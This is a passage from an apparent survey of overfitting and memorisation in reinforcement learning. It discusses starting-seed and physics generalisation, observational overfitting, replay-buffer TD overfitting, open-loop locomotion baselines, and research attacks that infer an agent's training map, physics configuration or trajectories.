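| Training seeds | Starting state × 20 | Starting state × 100 | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.13 | −110.31 | −106.0 | −114.8 |
| 5 | −53.93 | −64.51 | −69.0 | −106.3 |
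| 100 | −50.32 | −58.85 | −64.2 | −93.7 |

Widening the range of starting conditions by a factor of up to 20 made little difference. At a factor of 100, every group lost about 9 to 17 points, but agents with 100 seeds kept their lead of about 50 points over agents with one seed. Noise reduced that lead to 21 points. At the higher noise level, agents with two seeds scored −100.0, and agents with five did slightly worse.

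Aiming may explain the difference between these tests. An agent that has learned to use the box's position depends on accurate observations, so noise can harm it more than it harms an agent that always makes the same throw. Training on more seeds can therefore teach an agent to use the right information without making it robust to errors in that information. In the picture version of Acrobot, noise with a variance of 0.002 was enough to reduce every agent's score to about −200, roughly the worst possible, however many seeds it had trained on.

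Some researchers have claimed that model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns to predict its environment, is more robust. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added two outputs to their networks to predict the next state and the reward. Overfitting got worse. A gap appeared in Reacher, where there had been none, and the gap in Thrower grew. With few seeds, the predictions reflect only a small part of the environment, and the researchers conclude that learning them compounds the bias already in the data.

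### How far the two 2018 studies can be compared

Acrobot agents needed about 10 seeds and Thrower agents about five, while maze agents needed 1,000 or more levels to generalise well even in empty rooms. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to show that continuous states protect against overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues use the same formal test for the mazes and the continuous control tasks, splitting the starting states into a training set and a test set. But a maze's starting state includes its walls and objects, which shape the whole episode. In Cartpole and Acrobot, the effect of the starting state can fade or grow, but no part of that state stays fixed. In Thrower one box stays in place, and in ThrowerMulti five do. The number of seeds that agents need rises roughly in this order, from at most 10 in Cartpole and Acrobot to more than 100 in ThrowerMulti and more than 10,000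 in the masked pictures. These tasks also differ in difficulty, so the order is only suggestive.

The training methods differ as well. The maze study used A3C and reported results for the agents with the highest training reward out of 20 runs, whereas the control study used Double DQN and PPO and averaged five runs. Maze scores reach 2.1, while Thrower scores are penalties of 50 to 100, so the gaps can't be compared in size either. To isolate the effect of continuous states, researchers would have to keep the task, the algorithm and the variation between seeds the same.

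Splitting training and test sets by seed does not ensure that test starts differ much from training starts. In grids, two seeds may produce the same level. *RLiD* (2026) describes a box-pushing puzzle in which 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct boards, and 104 of the 124 distinct boards in the benchmark also occurred in training. The 2018 mazes have far too many possible arrangements for this to be likely. Real-valued starts almost never coincide, but they can be very close. In the standard version of Cartpole, each of the four starting numbers lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so every test start is similar to every training start. A zero gap between training and test performance on Cartpole is therefore weak evidence about performance from starts further away.

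### Newer tests with few starting conditions

Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents in the DeepMind Control Suite, a newer set of simulated robot tasks. They used five seeds when the state was a list of numbers and 30 when it was an image, then tested the agents on the full range of starts. The tasks were a version of Reacher and Finger Turn, in which a robot finger has to turn an object to a target position. Their Explore-Go method gave only a slight and uncertain advantage on new starts with numerical states, but it clearly helped in Finger Turn with images.

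Their distinction between reachable and unreachable test starts applies here too, but in a continuous space "reachable" means that some sequence of actions takes the agent arbitrarily close to the start. In most Control Suite tasks, every start is reachable from every other. The exceptions include Reacher and Finger Turn, because the agent can't move the target. Thrower also has unreachable starts, because the agent can't move the box during an episode. In such tasks, an agent can't practise for a new target just by exploring more from its old starts. Acrobot's starts are probably reachable from one another, yet agents trained on few seeds overfitted, so overfitting depends on which states an agent visits as well as which it can reach.

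A fixed set of starting positions can also distort a benchmark over time. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined CALVIN, where a robot arm has to complete chains of five tasks. The blocks on the table start anywhere within a range during training, but the official test always puts them in the same positions. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, the average number of tasks completed by the model X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14. The averages for two earlier models fell by 0.75 and 0.50.

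The models had not trained in the test scene, so they can't simply have memorised its positions. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to repeated tuning of models to the same benchmark. The larger drops for later models support this, although higher scores also have more room to fall, and the official positions may happen to be easier than average. On LIBERO, another robot benchmark, new starting conditions from the same generator changed success rates by less than one percentage point.

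### New start-goal pairs

The training method also affects how well an agent copes with new starts. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared PPO, which learns by trial and error, with behaviour cloning, which learns to copy recorded actions, in this case those of the shortest routes. Both agents had to find their way between two points in simulated buildings, and trained on 2,000 pairs of starts and goals in each of four buildings.

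The environment is only partly continuous. Starting positions and headings can vary freely, but the agent can only move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It has no momentum, so two routes with the same forward steps in a different order lead to the same place, much as in a grid, unless walls interfere. The agent sees a camera image and the direction and distance of the goal, and uses memory to make up for what it can't see.

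The cloning agent succeeded on about 96% of training pairs. Song also measured SPL (success weighted by path length), which reduces the credit for a success when the agent takes a detour. If the shortest route is 8 metres and the agent walks 10, a success counts as 0.8. The cloning agent's SPL on training pairs was 13 percentage points higher than PPO's. But on new pairs in the same buildings, PPO did better on both measures and reached the goal 96.75% of the time. PPO also did better in 14 new buildings.

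Song then gave the cloning agent 2,000 more shortest routes per building. Its SPL on new pairs nearly matched PPO's, but the agent still reached the goal much less often. When it succeeded, it took the shortest route, whereas PPO also reached the goal by longer routes.

Song's explanation is that PPO can join parts of earlier episodes, including failed ones, into a new route. The experiment does not isolate this ability. The paper's equations evaluate each PPO action by the rewards in the rest of the same episode, which does not directly join separate episodes. A simpler possibility is that PPO's training included recovering from its own mistakes, while the cloning agent was trained only on perfect routes.

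Training in four buildings instead of one improved both agents' results in new buildings but worsened their results on new pairs in familiar buildings. Song suspects that the training examples conflict because similar pairs require different routes in different buildings.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) found a similar advantage for PPO with a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a container. Liu and colleagues started from a large pretrained model and compared further training by PPO with further training on demonstrations. PPO's advantage was largest in tests that changed the initial positions of the object, the container and the arm, and sometimes moved the object during the episode. It was smaller with new objects and instructions, and the methods differed little when only the visual appearance of the scene changed. Liu and colleagues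 note that small errors can carry a model trained only on demonstrations into unfamiliar states, while trial and error gives a model a chance to learn corrections.

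## Overfitting to physics, observations and stored data

In Cartpole, Reacher and Thrower, every seed uses the same physics and the same mapping from states to the numbers or images that the agent receives. An agent can overfit to both. Many continuous-control agents also learn from stored past experience, and they can overfit to that data even if the environment never changes.

### Physics that never varied

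An agent that has only balanced one pole can learn exactly how hard to push it. The same push may be too weak for a heavier pole. This is overfitting, but it need not involve memorisation. The pole's mass was the same in every episode, so training did not require the agent to learn how the right push depends on mass.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect using three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. The Deterministic version has the standard physics. The Random version draws new physics values for every episode from a range around the standard ones, and the Extreme version draws them from just outside that range. The values for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to travel 20 metres, are as follows.

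| Parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

The agents did not receive these values as inputs. They trained for 15,000 episodes on one version, and Packer and colleagues then recorded how often they succeeded on each of the three. Writing DR for the success rate after training on Deterministic and testing on Random, and so on, the summary scores are

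Default = DD

Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = ∛(DR × DE × RE)

The next table gives the results for PPO with an ordinary network without memory, in per cent.

| Task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| Acrobot | 87.2 | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| MountainCar | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Pendulum | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
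| Hopper | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |

The pattern is clearest in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where the agent coped with varied physics within the range it had trained on but did badly outside it. Hopper's interpolation score of 39.7% is harder to interpret because the agent practised with new values in every episode, so the score does not measure what it learned from a small training set. The agent may have needed more practice, or a single policy may not suit so many different bodies.

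The size of the drops also depends on the parameter ranges, which Packer and colleagues picked by hand so that agents trained on standard physics would struggle in the Random version and fail in the Extreme one. Unfamiliar physics isn't always harder. In MountainCar, where the agent pushes a car up a hill, extrapolation scores were higher than interpolation scores, probably because the Extreme version includes light cars and strong pushes.

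Some HalfCheetah agents trained on varied physics learned to lean forward and take short, stiff steps, which made them slower but helped them recover from stumbles. EPOpt, a more specialised method that concentrates training on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward, raised PPO's average extrapolation score from 48% to 59%. Most of that improvement came from Pendulum, which ordinary PPO had failed to learn. Without Pendulum, the improvement was about two percentage points.

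*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) uses a design closer to a split by level. Agents learn from data in which a robot's mass and damping are 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values, and are tested at 1.0 and 2.0 times those values. With only two training settings, an agent with memory could learn a separate policy for each and choose between them based on the robot's movements. That would be memorisation, because the agent would have to recognise a training setting.

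### Learning about other physics from one setting

Researchers often know the equations of a simulator, even if they can collect experience in only one version of it. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use those equations to work out what would have happened in slightly different conditions. Their "context" c can include gravity, mass and length, as well as the agent's goal. Suppose the agent took an action in the training context, received reward r and reached state s′. For a context that differs by Δ, their method, context sample enhancement, adds an artificial experience with

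new next state = s′ + (∂s′/∂c)Δ

new reward = r + (∂r/∂c)Δ + (∂r/∂s′)(∂s′/∂c)Δ

The derivatives measure how much the next state and the reward change when the context changes slightly. In a one-dimensional version of the paper's simplest task, the next state is s′ = s + a + c and the reward is s′ × c. An agent trains with c = 0. From s = 0.2 it chooses a = 0.5, reaches 0.7 and receives a reward of 0. For c = 0.1 the method gives a next state of 0.8 and a reward of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The correct reward is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the error is 0.01. Doubling c to 0.2 would quadruple the error to 0.04.

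Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in the resulting Q-values also grows with the square of the change in context, if the dynamics and rewards are smooth enough. As in Harder and Peitz's result on value functions, episodes must not separate too fast for the discount to compensate. Chapman and colleagues checked the growth rate on a five-by-six gridworld where the agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes slips. The squares are discrete, but the probability of slipping can take any value between 0 and 1. The measured error grew roughly with the square of the change in that probability. Learning about one version of an environment from another can therefore depend on smooth changes between versions, even if the states are discrete.

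For the continuous tasks, the agents learned with SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), an algorithm for real-valued actions that reuses stored experience. Each agent trained in one context, and the method added artificial experience from contexts 0.1 away. These agents were compared with ordinary SAC agents and with agents that received real experience from nearby contexts, an approach called domain randomisation. Each result is an average over ten agents.

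In the simplest task, the artificial experience worked about as well as real experience and much better than none. But the reward in that task's training context is zero everywhere, so the ordinary agent had nothing to learn from. All the agents also received the context as an input, but it never changed while the ordinary agents were training, so they could not learn what it meant.

The results for physics alone are mixed. In a pendulum task, the method helped when gravity changed but made little difference when the length did. The ordinary agents did best when the mass, which was 1 in training, rose above about 1.6. They also did best under changed gravity in a version of Cartpole where Chapman and colleagues trained the agents with DQN. The method's advantage was often clearer when the goal changed. Agents trained with it to run at a speed of 2 did nearly as well with target speeds between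 0 and 2, while the ordinary agents got worse. Above 2.6, the ordinary agents did best again. Going slightly beyond the training context can help, but the approximation gives no guarantee far from it.

### Observations that mean something in only one level

An agent can fail when levels share the same physics but look different, which Song and colleagues (2019) call observational overfitting. One of their examples is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with 47 training levels and 11 test levels. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a network, and found that their agent depended heavily on the timer and scoreboard. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

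The timer is useful because it advances as the player progresses. With the scoreboard covered during training, average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvements are probably real, but they don't account for most of the difference between training and test.

To study the problem without changing the game itself, Song and colleagues divide each observation into two parts:

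observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state, and h combines the outputs of f and g_θ. The function f is the same in every level and produces features such as the image of the player and the enemies. The function g_θ depends on the level's seed θ and produces features such as the background. The memorisation test described earlier showed agents only the output of g_θ. Here they see both outputs, so there is a policy that works in every level.

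The simplest case is a linear control problem. The state and cost follow

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ

cost = Σ (sₜᵀQsₜ + aₜᵀRaₜ)

where A, B, Q and R are fixed matrices, and a lower cost is better. The agent sees

oₜ = (W_c sₜ, W_θ sₜ)

and chooses the action aₜ = Koₜ. The matrix W_c never changes, but W_θ is different in each level. Both contain complete information about the state. If the best action is Ps, then in a single training level every matrix of the form

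K = (αPW_cᵀ, (1 − α)PW_θᵀ)

gives exactly that action, whatever the value of α. Only α = 1 is right in every level, because it ignores the part that changes.

Suppose the state is one number, the next state is s + a, and the agent should bring it to zero. The best action is −s. The agent sees s and gs, where g is 1 in the training level and −1 in a new one. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the cost, splits the work equally if both weights start at zero:

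a = −0.5s − 0.5gs

In training, this gives −s, which is perfect. In the new level, the two terms cancel and the agent does nothing. A second training level with g = −1 would have forced the weight on gs to zero.

Song and colleagues derive the average cost on a new level for a larger version of this one-step problem, with n numbers in the state, p irrelevant numbers in the observation and m training levels whose encodings don't overlap. If all weights start at zero, their formula simplifies to

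n/(2(m + 1)²) × (1 + mn/p)

With n = 10 and p = 1,000, this is 1.26 after one training level and 0.05 after ten. Doing nothing costs 5.

Starting the weights at random values adds another cost. If these values have a variance of 1, the extra cost is 50 after ten training levels, so the agent does far worse than if it did nothing. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that matter for the training observations. The random values in all other directions remain and affect the agent's actions on a new level. This part of the generalisation gap is not memorisation, because it comes from values that training left unchanged.

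### Why a larger network can ignore more

Song and colleagues then replaced the single matrix K in the full linear problem with a product of several matrices, K₀K₁…K_j. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the larger network can't represent any policy that a single matrix can't, but adding layers or making them wider still reduced the generalisation gap. The final weights also became smaller overall, which suggests that the extra layers steered gradient descent towards simpler solutions. This kind of inductive bias is called implicit regularisation because it works without an explicit penalty.

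Other experiments used standard control tasks with nonlinear physics, where agents trained with PPO on ten levels received 30 numbers from f and 100 from g_θ. Wider or deeper networks often did better on new levels, but the result depended on the task and the type of network. Adding tanh layers helped in Cartpole but could interfere with training in HalfCheetah. In CoinRun, larger dense networks also generalised better.

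The 2018 maze study found no such pattern for dense networks. Song and colleagues suggest that extra size may help mainly with observational overfitting, where the agent has to ignore part of its input. In the mazes with random reward signs, by contrast, ignoring the layout would have reduced the agent's reward.

Observational overfitting is a borderline case of memorisation. In the linear problem, the agent has learned to read the state from a code that only one level uses, but it hasn't stored a route or a list of actions. If the code is different in every training level and the agent learns each one, as in the test that shows only g_θ, it has clearly memorised the levels. But an agent that relies on a clock in every training level has learned a rule that may be wrong in other levels.

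### Fitting the replay buffer too closely

Off-policy methods such as DQN and SAC store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Each stored transition contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The network that estimates Q-values trains to reduce the squared temporal-difference (TD) error,

(r + γQ̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network and a′ is the next action. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the copy values the next state and action at 10, the target is 10. An estimate of 8 has an error of 2, or 4 when squared.

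More updates per step should let an agent learn more from the same experience, but in practice too many make it perform worse. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) investigated why by training SAC agents with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step, mainly on a task with a simulated fish. Performance fell as the number of updates rose.

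Performance may have fallen because the agents collected poor experience. To test this, Li and colleagues gave all of them the same recorded experience from a successful agent, but performance still fell. It also fell when they shuffled the recording so that the kind of data no longer changed over time. As performance fell, the agents overestimated the values of untried actions in some tasks but not in the fish task.

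The TD error on transitions the agent had not trained on (the validation TD error) matched the decline best. The researchers compared measures by using each one to choose among the four update rates, then ranking the choices by the reward they led to. A rank of 1 is best, and picking at random would average 2.5. In the fish task, choosing the lowest validation TD error gave an average rank of 1.36, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for the other measures. Over seven tasks the advantage was much smaller, at 1.61 against 1.70 for the next best measure. The researchers had chosen the fish task because its decline was the largest, so its result probably overstates the measure's general usefulness.

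Li and colleagues also used validation error during training. They trained several agents on a shared buffer, each with a different remedy for overfitting, and usually let the agent with the lowest validation error act. Over 13 tasks, this selection method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single remedy. In the fish task, choosing by training error instead favoured the agent with no remedy and led to worse performance. The shared buffer matters because TD error rises with the size of the rewards, so with separate buffers an agent that had learned nothing could have the lowest error.

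Li and colleagues acknowledge that validation error is limited evidence of overfitting. The target comes from the network's own estimates and changes during training, so the error can be high for other reasons. In a version of Acrobot, the selection method chose a poor remedy.

*A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) measures overfitting by dividing validation TD error by training TD error. A ratio near 1 means little overfitting, and a higher ratio means more. The validation data come from test episodes, while the training buffer also contains experience from earlier versions of the policy, so differences between the two datasets could also affect the ratio.

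*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) found that more data reduced this kind of overfitting. Q-learning with more samples had lower validation error, learned faster and reached better final solutions. Training from a replay buffer gave lower validation error than training only on fresh experience, even though the buffer contained older data. Larger networks still performed better, because smaller ones could not represent the values well enough.

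### Why TD learning can resemble a lookup table

TD learning may favour separate answers for separate states even when the buffer is large. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why by splitting a value function into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number λ, which is close to 1 if its values change little from one step to the next and negative if they tend to flip sign. After training time t, the share of the initial error that remains in a pattern is

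e^(−t(1 − γλ))

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9. It earns 2 when it leaves A and nothing when it leaves B, so the true values are about 10.5 and 9.5. The average of the two values has λ = 1, and the difference between them has λ = −1. If both estimates start at zero, at t = 1 the agent has learned 85% of the difference but only 10% of the average, so it learns that A is better than B long before it learns how high both values are.

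TD learning fits sharp differences between successive states first and broad patterns later. Monte Carlo learning, which uses the actual total reward of each episode as its target, would reduce both kinds of error at the same rate. A table would end up with the correct values either way, but in a neural network, early training shapes the features that later training builds on. Lyle and colleagues found that networks that had first learned rapidly varying targets later interpolated poorly between training states, even after further training on a smoother value function.

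They also measured how much an update for one state changed the network's output for other states. Updates had little effect on other states in agents trained with TD methods, much as in a lookup table, but larger effects in agents trained with policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly. On tasks with frequent rewards, TD networks generalised less between states than networks with random, untrained weights.

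*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) compared the directions in which different examples push a network's weights. In TD learning, networks whose examples pushed in more similar directions had smaller generalisation gaps. In supervised learning the relationship seemed to be reversed. TD learning can also be more stable when updating one state has little effect on the predictions for others, because the update then doesn't disturb their targets.

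Overfitting to stored data is the closest of the three kinds to storing individual training examples. But it can occur without a change of level, and it can lower reward even in the training environment. In a small gridworld, many validation transitions would be exact copies of transitions in the buffer, so an agent could get a low validation error by storing a separate answer for each one. Copies are rare in a continuous task, so validation error is a better test there of whether the estimates carry over to new states.

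### Walking without using the state

An agent can also do well in some continuous tasks without choosing its actions from the state. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint of a simulated robot a fixed rhythm. The desired position of joint i at time t is

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

where aᵢ sets the size of the movement, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not. A search algorithm tried different settings and kept those that earned the most reward. The complete movement has only about a dozen adjustable numbers, and a computer can work it out before the episode begins.

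The table gives average rewards after a million training steps, and after three million for the fixed rhythms in the last column.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Fixed rhythms | Fixed rhythms, three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

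In Swimmer, the fixed rhythms beat every learning algorithm in the comparison, but in the other tasks they reached between 23% and 47% of SAC's reward with the same training budget. The PPO figures for Hopper and Walker are identical in the paper, even in their margins of error, so one may be a copying mistake. Ant, Hopper and Walker normally give a bonus for every step in which the robot stays healthy, up to about 1,000 in total, so part of these scores may reflect staying upright instead of moving forward.

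The robots were not entirely without feedback. A simple controller turned each desired joint position into a torque:

torque = k_p × (desired position − actual position) − k_d × joint speed

The controller uses each joint's current position and speed to correct errors. SAC and PPO had to learn to produce torques themselves. Raffin and colleagues treat the controller as part of the environment because real robots usually have one. They also observe that its torques look periodic, so further oscillators might be able to replace the controller. The experiment shows that good movement in Swimmer doesn't require a policy that responds to the state, but it doesn't show that a fixed list of torques would be enough.

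Unlike Brute's stored action sequences, a steady gait can work from slightly different starts if the body settles into the same movement. Such a gait could have almost no generalisation gap across starting seeds even though its rhythm does not depend on the state. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to respond to unfamiliar situations.

The state mattered when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots in random directions about 50 times per episode. The fixed rhythms lost performance because they could not react to the pushes. Errors in the first sensor reading did not affect the fixed rhythms but sharply reduced SAC's scores. When the researchers trained SAC with noise in that reading, the agent learned to do without it. The original agent depended on an input it didn't need, much like the agents that depended on the scoreboard in *Sonic*.

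The researchers also transferred policies from a simulator to a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints. SAC slowed from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the real robot, while the fixed rhythms slowed from 0.55 to 0.36. The simulator left out the dynamics of the motors, and SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulator.

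## What a trained policy reveals about its training data

A trained policy may give commands that work only in one simulator, and someone who can query the policy may be able to use them to infer the environment or data it was trained on. Most research on this comes from the study of privacy, where one worry is that a household robot could reveal the floor plan of a home. Researchers can also use the same methods to look for memorisation in a trained agent.

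### Recovering a floor plan

Pan and colleagues, whose agent kept to its old route after the obstacles were gone, reasoned that an attacker could find an agent's training map by searching for a map on which the agent's actions would be optimal. They tried this on 20 maps of 7 × 7 squares, laid out like simple floor plans. The agents received the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, and could move in four directions or stay put. They earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 whenever they stayed put or hit an obstacle.

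The attacker can ask the policy what it would do but can't see its weights. The attacker also knows the rewards, the position of the goal, the outer walls and the rules of the floor plans: all free squares connect, and inner walls are one square thick. Only the positions of the inner walls are unknown. The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate maps over many rounds:

1. Generate random maps that obey the rules.
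2. Train a policy on each map and count the states in which it chooses the same action as the target policy. This count is the map's score.
3. Keep the maps with the highest scores. Create the others for the next round by copying a stretch of squares from one map into another, then switching each square between free and wall with a probability of 5%.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the map with the highest score.

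Two policies that output probabilities agree in a state if their probabilities are almost the same. Pan and colleagues ran the search eight times for each agent because a single run can get stuck on a mediocre map.

| Search method | Policy-gradient agents | DQN agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps | 68.55% | 61.31% |
| Search by reinforcement learning | 71.42% | 81.63% |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.83% | 89.55% |

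These recovery rates are the share of squares that the search correctly labels as free or wall, not the share of maps it reconstructs perfectly. A rate of 95.83% means about two mistakes in 49 squares, and 89.55% means about five. The appropriate baseline is the 61% to 69% from random search.

The attacker had more information about the policy-gradient agents, which gave a probability for every action, than about the DQN agents, which gave only their chosen action. The difference between the two kinds of agent therefore doesn't show that policy-gradient agents memorise more.

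### Why recovery does not prove harmful memorisation

Any policy that is optimal for one map carries information about that map. Suppose the goal is two squares to the right of an agent and the agent moves up. If that is the best move, there must be a wall between them. An observer can work this out whether the agent stored the route or planned it from a full view of the map.

A planning agent gets its information about the walls from its current observations, so an attacker who has the policy but not the original building learns nothing about them. Pan and colleagues expect their method to fail against such an agent. If an agent has stored the route, the information is in its weights, which then depend on the training map in the way that the mutual-information bound penalises.

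In this experiment, the inputs alone imply that the agents had stored something, because the eight distances don't show the goal and no general rule could have led an agent straight to it on an unfamiliar map. The recovery rate also shows that the stored behaviour was detailed enough to reconstruct most of the walls. But this memorisation would not harm a robot that only works in one building, and the search doesn't test how the agent performs in another.

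A useful control would be to run the same search on an agent trained on many maps. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, a study of how to make an agent forget one of its training environments. They trained DQN agents on 20 grids and used a similar genetic algorithm to infer a 5 × 5 map. The search recovered about 50% of the map before unlearning and 20% afterwards. If each square is either free or blocked, a random guess would get about half of them right, so 50% is weak evidence that the agent had stored the map, and 20% would be much worse than guessing. Ye and colleagues say they use the search only to compare an agent before and after unlearning, not to demonstrate a strong attack.

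Another agent was retrained from scratch without the map that the original agent was supposed to forget. It did almost as well on that map as the original agent, because it had learned from the other maps how to avoid obstacles and reach a target. A good score on a training map therefore doesn't prove that the agent memorised it.

Ye and colleagues count this as a failure to forget, because they define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it. One of their methods trains the agent to earn less reward on the chosen map, and it raised the average number of steps there from 19.34 to 55.8. Performance on other maps, including new ones, changed little. But an agent that fails on one map and succeeds on the rest must somehow distinguish that map from the others. The method therefore increases memorisation as defined so far, because it makes the agent's behaviour depend more on a particular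 level.

### Choosing among candidate robots

For continuous control, Pan and colleagues gave the attacker an easier problem. The attacker has a policy and a short list of robot configurations, and must identify the one used in training. Hopper and HalfCheetah each had six configurations: a light or heavy torso, slippery or rough joints, and weak or strong motors. Bipedal Walker, another two-legged robot, had nine. The car-racing simulator TORCS had five levels of surface friction.

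The attack relies on shadow models, which are policies the attacker trains as stand-ins for the unknown one. The attacker chooses the training configuration for each shadow policy, and so knows the correct answers. The attacker runs every shadow policy in all the configurations and records the mean and variance of its reward in each. For Hopper, this gives 12 numbers per policy. The attacker trains a linear classifier to predict the training configuration from these numbers and applies it to the unknown policy.

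| Task | Candidates | Accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 82.3% | 16.7% |
| Bipedal Walker | 9 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| TORCS | 5 | 94.3% | 20.0% |

A policy doesn't always earn the most reward in the configuration it trained on, so the classifier needs the whole pattern of rewards across configurations. In TORCS, for example, a policy trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough ones.

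Pan and colleagues trained 32 policies for each configuration, using eight as shadow policies to fit the classifier and the other 24 to test it. The shadow policies therefore came from the same algorithm and settings as the policies under attack. An attacker who had to guess these would probably do worse.

In the three walking and running tasks, every training episode used a new environment seed, so overfitting to a few starting conditions probably does not explain the classifier's results. The classifier more likely detected overfitting to physics, which can occur without memorisation.

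### Was this trajectory in the training data?

A membership inference attack tests whether a model's training data included a particular record. In supervised learning, models are often more confident about examples they have trained on. In *Where Did You Learn That From?*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) applied membership inference to reinforcement learning, with a whole trajectory as the record.

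The study used batch reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories instead of gathering its own. A system that learns to recommend medical treatments from patients' records works this way. One algorithm, DDPG, controlled a simulated robot to produce the recordings, and another, BCQ (Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning), learned a policy from them. BCQ chooses the action with the highest estimated value from among actions similar to those in the data, so its policies stay close to the recorded behaviour.

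The attacker records a batch of trajectories, trains a shadow policy on them, and lets that policy act from the same starting states. Each example for the classifier is a pair of trajectories with the same start, one recorded and one produced by the shadow policy. A pair is positive if the shadow policy was trained on the recorded trajectory, and negative otherwise. The classifier's input is only the actions. Hopper has three joints, so a pair of 500-step trajectories becomes a table of 6 × 500 numbers.

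Gomrokchi and colleagues tested the attack on single trajectories and on groups of 50, with different limits on episode length. The table gives the accuracy for the shortest and longest limits in each task.

| Task | Episode limit | Single trajectories | Groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 → 500 steps | 67% → 84% | 72% → 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 → 200 steps | 55% → 81% | 65% → 96% |
| Ant | 10 → 200 steps | 62% → 79% | 88% → 98% |

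The abstract of the paper's 2022 revision reports accuracies of more than 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups, which are close to the best results. The 84% applies only to Hopper with the longest episodes, and its margin of error is 11 percentage points.

The attack depends on correlation within a trajectory. Each action leads to a new state, which influences the next action, so a long sequence can be distinctive even if each step is ordinary. Although BCQ's replay buffer splits the recordings into separate transitions and shuffles them before training, the trained policy still acts in sequence, and its movements can resemble the recordings. When Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the classifier on steps drawn at random from the whole batch instead of intact trajectories, its accuracy fell. Random sampling mixes steps from different trajectories as well as destroying their order,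 so this result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

Longer episodes may also help because they give the classifier more to compare and let the agent collect more reward and learn a better policy.

The choice of negative examples affects what these accuracies mean. Gomrokchi and colleagues label a pair by whether both trajectories belong to the same trained model. Suppose the positive trajectories come from a robot that takes short, quick hops and the negative ones from a robot that takes long, slow hops. BCQ will copy the short hops, and a classifier can get every pair right by comparing gaits. But it would wrongly classify a short-hop trajectory left out of training as training data. If the trajectories differed in this way, the accuracy would measure how well the classifier recognises the source of the data and would overstate how much the agent remembers of individual trajectories. To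 rule this out, researchers would have to record all the trajectories with one fixed policy and train on only half of them.

*TrajDeleter* (2024), which studies how to make agents forget trajectories, gives another reason for caution. In its experiments with recorded data, the training loss was nearly the same for trajectories the agent had trained on and those it had not. An agent that had memorised individual trajectories would probably have a noticeably lower loss on them.

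### A fairer contrast in robot models

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They split the demonstrations in each of four LIBERO datasets in half, trained the models further on one half, and kept the other half as negative examples.

Their simplest attack shows the model a single moment from a demonstration and compares its action with the recorded one:

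membership score = −(sum of the absolute differences between the two actions)

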